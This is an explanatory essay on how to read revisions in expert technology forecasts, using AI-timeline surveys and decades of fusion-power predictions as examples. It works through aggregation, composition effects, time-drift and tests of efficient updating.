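# Do changes in expert technology forecasts from one survey to the next carry information about progress?

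## What a survey's median date is and what can change it

Technology forecasting surveys ask specialists when a milestone will arrive, such as a working fusion power plant or a quantum computer that can break today's encryption. Organisers usually summarise the replies with a *median date*, the year by which a person's or group's forecast gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. In several fields, organisers have repeated the same question for years or decades. The median date changes from one survey to the next, and people who follow the field often take the change as news about the technology.

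In a well-known example, AI researchers' median date for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This change might suggest that HLMI is 13 years closer than it had seemed, that researchers saw something between the surveys that changed their minds, or that the next survey will give an earlier date again. Different people may also have answered the second survey. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat the shift as part of a real signal because prediction markets and models based on computing power have moved in the same direction. The strength of that agreement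 as evidence depends on whether the methods are independent and on how the 2047 date was calculated from the researchers' answers.

### From individual answers to one date

The organisers of the AI survey asked the question in two forms. Half the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half were given three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimated the chance of HLMI within each. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points. They averaged these curves year by year into a single curve, called an *aggregate forecast*, and read off the year in which it crossed 50%.

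Respondents never saw the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that a gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three, so some of the fits distort people's answers. When he used curves that match all three points, the aggregate hardly changed. The method of combining the curves matters more, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that in 2025 five engineers each estimate the chance that a certain machine will exist by each of four years.

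| | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2055 | By 2065 | Own median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 2035 |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 2045 |
| Carla | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 2055 |
| Dev | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 2100 |
| Erik | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 2150 |
| Average | 16% | 33% | 43% | 50% | |

The median of the five personal dates is Carla's, 2055. Averaging the probabilities, as Grace and colleagues do, gives 2065, and averaging the dates gives 2077. All three are defensible summaries of the same replies, but analysts mostly avoid averaging dates because a few very late answers can make the average much later, and no answer can be in the past to offset them. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey with an answer scale running from 2012 to 5000. In one group of respondents, the median answer for a 50% chance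 of human-level AI was 2040 and the mean was 2073.

The table holds *fixed-date probabilities*, the chance that a milestone arrives by a named calendar year. Many surveys instead collect *fixed-horizon probabilities*, the chance that it arrives within a set number of years of the survey. Confusing the two can reverse the apparent direction of a change. In 2025 Carla puts 30% on the machine arriving by 2045 and 10% on its arriving within ten years. When she answers again in 2035, the machine has not arrived and she has learned nothing else. She drops the 10% she had placed on the past decade and scales up the remaining 90% to total 100%. She had placed 20 points on the years 2035 to 2045, and 20 out of 90 is about 22%. Her chance for 2045 therefore falls from 30% to 22%, while her chance for "within ten years" rises from 10% to 22%. Her median date moves from 2055 to 2060. Carla could seem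 more pessimistic by one measure and more optimistic by the other, though her view of the technology has not changed.

The slip in her median date is *drift without news*, a change caused only by time passing without the milestone arriving. The same confusion can arise with the AI surveys, because half their respondents answer for periods that start at the survey, so "within ten years" covers different calendar years in each edition. Adamczewski gives this as one reason for fitting whole curves before comparing editions.

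### What can move the date

The difference between two successive forecasts of the same event is a *forecast revision*. New evidence about the technology or the passing of time can cause one. The other possible causes are a change of respondents, sampling error, a change in the question's wording or the aggregation method, the influence of other people's opinions on respondents, and respondents' stake in the answer.

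Changing the respondents can move a survey's date a lot, even if nobody changes their mind. If Erik leaves the invented panel and a newcomer, Fay, who agrees with Ana on everything, replaces him, the middle personal date moves from 2055 to 2045. The year in which the averaged curve crosses 50% moves from 2065 to about 2046, a revision of about 19 years. This is a *composition effect*, and *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives it as the reason for following individual forecasters over time as well as aggregates. Real groups differ enough for the effect to matter. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found that AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI in about half the time that those with North American first degrees did. A survey that recruited more of the first group would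 report an earlier date.

Sampling error can change the median even when the organisers draw from the same population each time. If only three of the original five engineers had replied, the median would have been 2045 for three of the ten possible groups of three, 2055 for four and 2100 for the other three. Larger samples reduce this error, and the 2023 AI survey had 1,714 answers on HLMI. But a larger sample doesn't reduce disagreement among respondents. Adamczewski warns casual readers not to mistake the narrow band around a published average curve for the range of expert opinion, which covers almost the whole chart in this survey.

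Question wording affects the median date. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given periods and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Small choices in the analysis also change the date. Grace and colleagues give 2061 as the median from the 2016 survey, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who combined the 2016 answers by a different method, give 2058. Such effects distort the date itself more than the revision from one survey to the next. If the organisers keep the same wording and mix of question forms, both dates are distorted in a similar way, and much of the distortion cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If something changes between surveys, that change can itself move the date.

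Experts also read each other. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 students in Zurich estimate quantities such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border five times, and paid them for accuracy. When students could see the others' estimates between rounds, their answers converged and their confidence rose, but the group's error did not fall significantly. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments of this type, with 2,885 participants, and found that influence can help or harm accuracy. When most first guesses were low and a few were enormous, groups tended to improve if some members had more influence than others. Guesses about technology dates are often skewed in this way, so experts who listen to each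 other do not necessarily forecast worse. But their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered independently, which is the problem with the RAND argument from several methods moving together.

Finally, some respondents have a stake in the answer. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, studied a German and an Austrian *Delphi survey*, in which experts answer in two or more rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The more highly people rated their own knowledge of a subject, the more optimistic they were about it, and among the self-rated top experts, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributes this to their involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to get a technology built and adopted. A steady bias of this kind would again mostly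 cancel in a revision. But if investment in a field grows sharply between two surveys, more of the respondents may have companies and careers that depend on an early date, and that could move the median.

### Three meanings of "carries information"

People who say a revision carries information may mean that it reflects evidence the experts saw, that it brings the forecast closer to the true arrival date, or that it helps predict the next revision. One of these claims can be true when another is false.

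A forecaster who revises by the rules of probability changes her mind only when she learns something. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a test for this, in which the movement in her beliefs must equal, on average, the reduction in her uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, one can measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. Someone who goes from 50% to 80% has moved by 0.3², or 0.09, and her uncertainty has also dropped by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. Someone who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and then to 80% again has moved by 0.27 for the same reduction in uncertainty. If many forecasters show such a surplus over many questions, they are reacting to something other than evidence, or overreacting to it. The test can't be applied to a single revision, because the equality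 holds only on average. It also requires the probability of one fixed event, so it works for the probability that something happens by a fixed date but not for a median date, which drifts even without news.

A revision can improve the estimate without reflecting any evidence. If the invented machine arrives in 2046, the averaged forecast of the panel with Fay was right and that of the panel with Erik was off by 19 years, even though no one learned anything between the two forecasts. A revision based on evidence can also make the estimate worse. For example, experts may sensibly move their dates later after a failed experiment, and then a breakthrough arrives the following year.

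If forecasters already use everything they know, one revision should not predict the next, because only new information can change their forecasts and they cannot tell in advance which way it will point. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests revisions tended to be followed by revisions in the same direction. This pattern is usually called *under-reaction*, meaning that people revise too little when evidence arrives and make up the rest later. If AI researchers behave like Nordhaus's forecasters, the drop from 2060 to 2047 is a reason to expect a further drop and a sign that they had not yet taken in all the evidence they had. Whether his result applies to one-off technologies is an open question, since people forecasting the first machine of its kind don't get the repeated feedback that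 oil price forecasters get.

### Four checks

One way to check a revision is to see whether it also appears among matched respondents, the people who answered the same question in both surveys. A revision among them can't come from a change in who answered. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues again surveyed people who had taken part in the 2016 AI survey. Between the two full samples, the median date barely moved, from 2058 to 2060, though the later survey defined the milestone slightly more loosely. Among the 49 matched respondents, it moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Small samples are a common weakness of this check, but larger panels now exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses answers from 264 people who were asked the same question about AI's impact twice,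 nine months apart. Even a large matched panel can't rule out drift, mutual influence or changing stakes as causes of a revision.

A change in the median date is more likely to reflect progress if someone can name evidence that appeared between the two surveys and bears on the milestone. In 2016 AI researchers gave 2059 as the median date for an AI that writes a *New York Times* bestseller, and in 2019 they gave 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the transformer, a neural-network design that had greatly improved language processing in those years, may explain the change. That is plausible, but it is easy to find an explanation after the fact. The explanation is stronger when respondents gave it at the time.

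*Do related questions move with it?* If a new language technology brought the date for the bestseller closer, dates for other writing tasks should come closer too, but dates for unrelated tasks such as folding laundry need not. If the dates for every question move at once, the reason may only be a change of mood in the field. In the 2023 AI survey, 21 of the 32 narrower tasks that the organisers had also asked about in 2022 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Most of those tasks were less than ten years off to begin with, so their dates could not have come 13 years closer, as the date for HLMI did.

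Comparing both forecasts with later events tests most directly whether a revision improved the estimate, but this is possible only for dates that have passed. It also takes many milestones, because either forecast could be right about a single one by luck. Both HLMI dates, 2047 and 2060, are still far away, so for now the comparison can only work for the nearer tasks that the same researchers dated in the same surveys.

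## How a median date should move when nothing is learned

Judging a change in a median date requires knowing how far the date would have moved if the forecaster had learned nothing. Carla, the invented engineer, moved hers by five years after a decade without news. Other forecasters in her position should move theirs by 20 years, or by a few weeks, depending on how they spread their probability over the years.

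### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose a forecaster gives the machine a 30% chance of existing by 2045. Next year a laboratory will test a key component, and she thinks the test has one chance in four of succeeding. After a success she would raise her forecast to 60%, and after a failure she would lower it to 20%. Weighting each future forecast by its likelihood gives 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%, which is her forecast today. If the sum came to 35%, she would already have grounds for putting the chance at 35%. For any hypothesis H and any evidence E that may or may not turn up,

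P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave this rule its name. A rational forecaster's expected revision to a fixed-date probability must be zero, though she may still know which direction is more likely. In the example, a downward revision is three times as likely as an upward one, but only a third as large.

Yudkowsky illustrates a breach of the rule with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who described the logic of witch trials in 1631. The accusers took both a wicked life and a good life as proof of guilt, because they said witches pretend to be virtuous. A technology enthusiast makes the same mistake if they move the expected date closer after a successful experiment and also after a failed one, on the grounds that the engineers learned something from the failure.

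A forecast can follow the rule even if it will probably fall as time passes. Carla's probability that the machine would arrive by 2045 fell from 30% to 22% during a decade without news, and in 2025 she could have predicted that it would fall if the machine did not arrive. But she also saw a 10% chance that the machine would arrive by 2035, which would have raised her forecast for 2045 to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, equals her original forecast: 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 22.2% = 30%. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, describes the same pattern in forecasts of events that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state. Tomorrow's probability will very likely be slightly lower than today's, with a small chance of being much higher.

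How fast the probability falls depends on when the forecaster thinks the event is most likely to happen. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several examples. In mid-2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 20% chance that Putin and Zelenskyy would meet for peace talks before 2023. If a meeting was equally likely at any moment, that chance should have fallen to 11% after three months without one. Another example is whether India would reach 200 nuclear warheads. It had an estimated 160 and needed to build 40 more, so it was unlikely to get there early. A forecaster who gives this a 5% chance within a year, and thinks it would most likely happen late in the year, might still give it 4.4% if it hasn't happened after six months.

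Survey organisers stop asking about a milestone once it arrives. Arrival raises the milestone's probability to 100%, but that large upward revision ends the series, so the past surveys show only a run of small downward revisions. The experts therefore appear to have been steadily losing confidence, even if every one of them forecast well.

### The percentile rule

The same reasoning gives the new median date. Let F be the chance that a forecaster originally gave to arrival in the period that has now elapsed. She discards that share, which leaves 1 − F, and the new median is the date that splits the remainder in half. On her old curve, the probability accumulated by that date is

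F + (1 − F)/2 = (1 + F)/2.

So the new median is the date at percentile (1 + F)/2 of the old forecast. Carla had put a 10% probability on the first decade, so F is 0.1 and her new median is the 55th percentile of her old forecast, which falls in 2060.

Three forecasters who learn nothing new about the same machine can move their median dates by different amounts if each assumes a different *hazard rate*, the chance that the milestone arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet.

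One forecaster believes the machine has a constant hazard of 3% a year. The chance that it is still missing after *n* years is 0.97 to the power *n*, which falls to a half after 22.8 years. If it is still missing ten years later, she can rule out the 26% of her probability that fell in those years, so her new median is the 63rd percentile of her original distribution, 32.8 years after the first survey. That is again 22.8 years away, and her median date will keep moving one year later each year until the machine arrives. By the same arithmetic, a constant hazard of about 2.3% would keep the median 30 years away, as in the joke about fusion.

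Another forecaster thinks of the machine as a construction project with a schedule. Her probabilities follow a normal distribution centred 20 years ahead, with a standard deviation of 5 years. She gives the machine only a 2.3% chance of arriving in the first ten years. If it hasn't arrived by then, her new median is the 51.1st percentile of her original distribution, about seven weeks later than before. The median moves much more as the expected date approaches, and after 20 years without the machine it is 3.4 years later than it was at the start.

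The last forecaster has no view on how hard the machine is to build and relies only on how long people have been trying. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for such cases in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and used it to estimate how long humanity will last. If someone comes upon a process at a random moment in its life, it is as likely to be in its second half as in its first, so the median time remaining equals the time already elapsed. More generally, the chance that the process will continue for at least Y times as long as it already has is 1/(1 + Y). Here the process is the so far unsuccessful effort to build the machine. If work began in 1995, the median date in 2025 is 2055. In 2035 the effort is 40 years old and the median date is 2075, so the date moves two years later for each year that passes.

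| Survey year | Constant hazard of 3% | Normal distribution | Gott's rule, work begun in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2048 | 2045 | 2055 |
| 2035 | 2058 | 2045 | 2075 |
| 2045 | 2068 | 2048 | 2095 |

In all three columns, the median date slips at a rate equal to today's hazard rate divided by the hazard rate the forecaster expects at the median date. As a short time passes, the probability that the machine is still missing falls at today's hazard rate. The median date is when that probability will be half its current value, so the date must move later until the probability there has fallen by the same proportion. It moves further if the hazard rate there is lower. With a constant hazard, the ratio is 1. For the project with a schedule, today's hazard is tiny compared with the hazard near the deadline, so the ratio is close to 0. Under Gott's rule, the hazard is one divided by the age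 of the effort, so it will have halved by the median date, and the ratio is 2.

Gott's rule is the most disputed of the three. *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (Gott, 2007) gives the lower end of the rule's 95% range for future duration as 1/39 of the past duration, and by the formula the upper end is 39 times the past duration. Gott checked the range on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his first paper appeared and reported, with one case undecided, that it had held for 94.55% of them. But the range is so wide that this success rate doesn't show that the median is right. For a leader four years into office, it runs from five more weeks to 156 more years.

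The physicist Carlton Caves argued that Gott's rule cannot be universal. His *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) showed that Gott's calculation needs a particular starting assumption, in which every doubling of the total duration (10 to 20 years, 20 to 40, 40 to 80) gets equal weight. Caves (2008) conceded that the formula is true of a large collection of processes when their ages are unknown. But he argued that someone who knows the age should take her own prior view of how long such things last, rule out the durations that are already impossible, and keep the rest. The percentile rule follows the same procedure. On his argument, the slip of two years per year is right for people who start with equal weight on every doubling, and experts in a field usually know more than that.

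The median date can slip by more than two years per year. Suppose a forecaster thinks the machine is equally likely to be easy to build, with a hazard of 10% a year, or hard, with a hazard of 1%. Her median date in 2025 is 2042. After ten years without the machine, she gives only a 28% chance that it is easy, and her median date moves to the early 2070s, a slip of about 30 years in ten. This happens even if no experiment has failed, because ten years without the machine is itself evidence that the problem is probably hard.

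The rule is exact for one person's curve but not for an average of several people's curves. If all five engineers in the original invented panel update correctly in 2035, their average chance for 2065 falls from 50% to 47%, but applying the rule to the averaged curve gives 40%. The results differ because a single forecaster who held the average view would also trust Ana less, since she had given a 50% chance to the decade that just passed without the machine. In the survey average, her answer keeps the same weight as before. The percentile rule therefore tends to overstate how far an aggregate forecast should drift when the same people answer again.

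### Later without news, earlier only with it

Since F cannot be negative, (1 + F)/2 cannot be less than a half. If time passes without arrival, the median date can therefore stay where it is or move later, but it cannot move earlier. A later date may need no explanation, but an earlier one means that the respondents saw something or came to think differently, that different people answered, or that the organisers changed their method. In the AI researcher surveys, the median date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the next year's. With a constant hazard, the passage of time alone would have moved it to 2061, so the change to explain is 14 years rather than 13.

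An unchanged date can also carry information. If the constant-hazard forecaster names 2048 in both 2025 and 2035, her median has gone from 23 years away to 13, so her hazard rate must have risen from 3% to 5.3%. She has become much more optimistic. For the forecaster with the normal distribution, an unchanged date after ten years carries almost no information.

A median date that moves later can still reflect good news about progress. Suppose respondents give a median of 2048 in a 2025 survey, 2050 in 2030 and 2052 in 2035. Under a constant hazard, the passing of time alone would have moved the first date to 2053 by 2030, and the second to 2055 by 2035. Both times, the respondents' median was three years earlier than that. To make this comparison, an analyst needs the whole probability curve from the earlier survey, or at least the probability assigned to the years that have since passed,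 because a published median alone is compatible with every column of the table.

### Tests of efficient revision

Economists have developed tests of whether people revise their forecasts as they should, mostly using forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates. The tests compare different things.

Nordhaus compared revisions with earlier revisions, which one can do by fitting

revision now = *a* + *b* × previous revision + noise.

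Efficient forecasters have a *b* of zero, and a positive *b*, the usual result in his data, points to under-reaction. The test can be run before the outcome is known, a clear advantage for milestones that may be decades away, but it needs a lot of data. Five editions of a survey give only four revisions and three successive pairs. If each revision were independent and equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Sampling error can also hide under-reaction. If the middle one of three surveys draws a pessimistic sample, its date is too late, which pushes the first revision later and the second earlier, so the two tend to go in opposite directions. Sampling error alone produces a correlation of −0.5 between successive revisions, enough to hide a good deal of under-reaction.

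Drift causes the opposite problem. If the milestone keeps not arriving, each median date tends to be later than the last, so revisions run in the same direction even though nobody is under-reacting. The analyst has to subtract this drift before interpreting the revisions. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* gives the right baseline for a fixed-date probability, which is the old forecast recalculated on the assumption that the event has not yet happened. The revision left after subtracting that baseline should average zero and be unpredictable.

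Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared revisions with the errors that remained after them:

outcome − forecast = *c* + *β* × latest revision + noise.

If *β* is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, which means the forecasters moved too little; a negative *β* means they moved too far. Forecasters who make half of the change that the evidence warrants leave an error as large as their revision, so *β* is 1. If they make three quarters of the change, the error is a third as large as the revision and *β* is 1/3. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread under-reaction in the averages of professional forecasts, in the United States and elsewhere.

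They attributed it to the slow spread of information, and an average can under-react even when no individual does. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, examined 22 series of forecasts and found that individuals typically over-reacted to news while the average of the same people under-reacted. For example, suppose a large group of experts all expect a machine in 2060, but it will arrive in 2040. Each expert gets a private reading of the true date. The readings scatter evenly around 2040, and each is as reliable as the expert's prior belief. A rational expert moves halfway to her own reading, so the group's average moves to 2050. But the average of all the readings would be almost exactly 2040, so the group moved only half as far as its combined evidence justified. If everyone instead reacts 50% too strongly, which is roughly the excess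 that Bordalo and colleagues estimate, the average moves to 2045. That is still five years short, although each expert moved further than her own evidence justified.

The result for individuals is less certain. Fuhrer (2018) found that individuals also under-react, using surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and Europe and of American consumers. Bordalo and colleagues themselves found individual under-reaction for short-term interest rates. Under-reaction appears more consistently in average forecasts, and technology surveys usually report averages or medians.

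This test is harder to apply to technology than Nordhaus's because it needs outcomes, and a milestone has only one. Until the milestone is reached there are no errors to measure, and afterwards every revision has to be compared with the same date. By contrast, some of the series used by Bordalo and colleagues ran quarterly from 1968 to 2016, with a new outcome each quarter. The interpretation of *β* also assumes that people keep the same way of turning information into forecasts throughout, as Frydman and Stillwagon point out in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, and this is a strong assumption for technology surveys that span decades.

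The test based on movement and uncertainty, introduced earlier, comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. If a probability goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals

(2*p* − 1) × (*p* − *q*).

By conservation of expected evidence, *q* equals *p* on average, so the expression averages zero. For a question that eventually gets an answer, the expected total movement therefore equals the initial uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*). For example, someone watching two coin tosses and forecasting whether both will land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, her forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is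 3/16.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average the forecasters moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and people who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair met the test's standard almost exactly once the researchers had removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

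A handful of surveys is also too little data for this test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when the squared changes in the data add up to at least 3. If a probability shifts by 10 percentage points each time, every revision adds 0.01, so one needs 300 revisions, or 30 questions followed through ten revisions each. In one of their examples, a politician wins an election unless he commits a gaffe. An observer's estimate of his chances rises slightly every quiet day, so if he wins, it will have risen in a long run of tiny steps. Someone who applied a standard statistical test to that run alone would wrongly conclude that the observer was irrational. Forecasts for a technology that has not arrived follow the same pattern, except that the steps go down. Expected dates are even harder to test, because without knowing how uncertain people were, one can't tell whether a swing of 20 years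 is large. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be the likely result of rational updating under some circumstances.

### What the direction of a revision is worth

Under-reaction and excess movement require opposite corrections to the same change. Suppose the evidence justifies moving a median date from 2060 to 2040. Respondents who under-react by half announce 2050, ten years later than the evidence justifies. If they close half of the remaining gap each time, later surveys will give 2045 and then 2042 or 2043. A reader who knows they under-react can get a better estimate by extending the revision. Respondents who over-react by half announce 2030 and later come back to 2040. A reader who knows they over-react should reduce the change by a third and expect the next revision to go the other way.

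Excess movement can also come from mood changes unrelated to evidence, in which case a revision may even go in the wrong direction. If these random shifts are typically as large as the justified ones, a revision goes in the right direction only about three times in four, and on average half of it is noise.

A run of revisions in one direction can have causes other than under-reaction. Augenblick and Rabin show that people with confirmation bias, who give too much weight to what they already believe, also keep revising in the direction of their first piece of evidence. They end up overconfident, whereas people who under-react end up underconfident. Herding can produce a similar run as an opinion spreads from one expert to the next. Nordhaus's test cannot separate these explanations because all of them produce positively correlated revisions. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test can in principle,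 because it shows whether the truth lay further in the direction of the revisions, but it only works for milestones whose outcome is known.

Whether experts over-react or under-react may depend on the strength of the news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* reports over-reaction to weak evidence and under-reaction to strong evidence in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. If technology experts behave the same way, a shift in their forecasts is probably too large after a year of minor announcements and too small after a major experimental result.

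## Fusion power: forecasts from 1968 to 2026

A fusion power station would make electricity from the heat released when light atomic nuclei join. No such station has yet supplied a grid, so every forecast whose date has passed was too early. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints a forecast from February 1968, in which David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years later. If development had begun in 1973, that would have meant 1993 to 2003. In 2018, optimistic estimates put the first plants no earlier than 2040. Measured from the middle of Rose's range, the date had slipped 42 years in 50, whereas it would have slipped 50 years for a forecaster who learned nothing and assumed a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of arrival each year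 if fusion had not yet arrived.

Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls a faster slip. In 60 years of plasma physics, he heard that the reactor was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, 20 years away after 20 years and 30 years away after 30. He concludes that "the only time scale is the elapsed time", which is Gott's rule and moves the forecast date two years later each year. Published forecasts are less regular. If the research began around 1955, the rule gives 13 years for 1968, when Rose said at least 20, and more than 65 years for the early 2020s, when most published figures were between 15 and 30.

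Turchi, who works for a fusion start-up, adds that engineers used to tell the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. A long run of slipping dates therefore doesn't show that a technology will never arrive. He thinks electric propulsion succeeded because engineers could quickly build and test a series of thrusters, while a useful fusion experiment may be too big and expensive for that.

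### Dates that depended on money

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for magnetic fusion with five schedules, each tied to a budget. A demonstration reactor would run in 1990 with the largest budget and in 2005 with a moderate one. The planners gave no date for the smallest budget because they thought the programme might never reach that stage.

The planners had made conditional forecasts, of the form "if the government spends this much, the reactor will run by then", but the government didn't spend that much. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, describes a surge of funding during the energy crisis of the 1970s, a collapse when oil prices fell in the late 1980s, and then about twenty years of stagnation. The absence of a reactor in 2005 is therefore no evidence either way about whether the planners judged the engineering correctly.

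A forecaster who wants to turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one also has to estimate the chance that the money will be approved. Suppose a planner in 1976 gave a demonstration reactor a 70% chance of running by 2005 with the moderate budget and 5% without it, and thought the budget had a 20% chance of approval. The overall chance was 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%. A reader who remembered only "fusion by 2005" would have thought the planner far more confident than that. Once it was clear that the money wasn't coming, the planner would have been right to lower the forecast from 18% to 5% without having learned anything new about the physics.

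Lack of money is a weaker excuse if poor results led to the cuts. Paz-Soldan ties the budgets to oil prices, in which case the cuts are little evidence of how hard fusion is. But if legislators also cut funding because the machines had disappointed them, the lack of money was partly a result of fusion not working.

### Forty-five publications and a joke

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) made the most ambitious attempt to measure how fusion forecasts have changed. They searched three databases of academic literature for texts on fusion containing phrases such as "years away", "always years" or "breakthrough", and followed up related sources. They found 45 publications from 1986 to 2022, including journal articles, government reports and magazine pieces. From each they took the number of years until fusion, using the midpoint if the text gave a range.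 This produced 23 figures for a demonstration plant that sends power to the grid and 26 for a first commercial plant. These forecasts were volunteered, whereas the experts in Japan's national surveys were asked to date fusion milestones.

In straight-line fits to the forecasts, the expected wait for a demonstration plant shrank by 0.25 years per year and the wait for a commercial plant by 0.43. Takeda and colleagues take this as proof that expectations have advanced and that the cynics are wrong. But the expected date is the year of publication plus the wait, so it still moved later, by 0.75 years per year for the demonstration plant and 0.57 for the commercial plant.

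Either slope could arise without forecasters learning anything new. A forecaster who learned nothing would still move their median date back by 0.75 years per year if they thought today's hazard was three quarters of the hazard at that date. The slopes may also be due to chance. If there were no trend, a slope at least this steep would appear about one time in five for demonstration plants (p = 0.21) and one time in six for commercial plants (p = 0.17). One sentence in the article swaps the slopes for the two types of plant, but the next sentence and the table have them right.

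Curves fit the figures better, and the patterns are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017 and 0.004). On the fitted curves, the expected wait was longest in 2006 for demonstration plants, at 29.2 years, and in 2001 for commercial plants, at 53 years. Takeda and colleagues conclude that fusion was 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023 (dates counted back from 2023).

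| Year | Years away | Expected date | Slip per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 1.9 years |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | about 1 year |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | none |

The four waits are points on the fitted curve for demonstration plants, apparently at 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022. If so, every forecast date would be a year earlier, but the slips would be unchanged. The forecast date slipped at nearly the pace of Gott's rule in the first decade, at the pace of a constant hazard in the second, and not at all in the third. The acceleration that Takeda and colleagues see in the last decade is the forecast date no longer slipping. That can still be good news, because a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard would have to raise it from 2.5% to 3.8% a year to shorten the wait from 27.8 years to 17.8.

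The early part of the table is based on very little evidence. Only two of the figures for demonstration plants date from before 2004. A physics magazine put fusion at least 25 years away in 2000, and a 1989 report by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California contains the words "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away". The first row, and therefore the 19-year revision that follows it, depends mostly on the 1989 remark, which is in the past tense.

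Many of the other figures are not forecasts. At least 12 of the 45 publications are in the data because they repeat the joke that fusion is always some number of years away, and they supply 11 of the 26 figures for commercial plants. One is a 2011 book that mentions the joke to dispel it, which Takeda and colleagues count as an estimate of 50 years. Another is a chapter that Takeda co-wrote in 2018. Takeda and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that a writer can choose between versions of the joke with 30, 40 or 50 years, and will choose the one that matches their own expectations. The number in the joke did change, from 25 or 30 in 1986 to 50 between 1996 and 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018. That may well reflect the mood of the field, but people who repeat the joke are making fun of such forecasts, so it is odd to count it as one.

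Without the jokes, the estimates for commercial plants still rise and then fall. They lie between 30 and 50 years up to 1998, between 47 and 81 from 2003 to 2005, and between 10 and 30 from 2016 onwards, with two others in between (20 years in 2006 and 60 in 2012). So writers on fusion probably did become gloomier and then more hopeful, but it is hard to say by how much, because Takeda and colleagues also count lower limits as estimates. They recorded eight years for a 2022 article which reported that most companies expected no fusion power on any grid "until the 2030s at the earliest".

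The whole pattern could also be a composition effect, because the writers differ from year to year. The list contains one pair of forecasts by the same writers. Garry McCracken and Peter Stott wrote in their book *Fusion: The Energy of the Universe* that a plant could be putting electricity into the grid within 30 years, and the sentence appears in the data for 2005 and again for the 2012 edition. Their date moved from 2035 to 2042, perhaps only because nobody revised the sentence.

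Some of the forecast dates have now passed, and they were too early. The 1989 remark gave 1999 or 2009, a 2005 article gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and a 2016 article put commercial fusion electricity probably ten years away. The later dates that became common around 2000 were therefore an improvement. The passage of time alone would have produced some of that improvement, because forecasters have to pick a later date when their old one is about to pass.

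### What fusion companies tell their trade body

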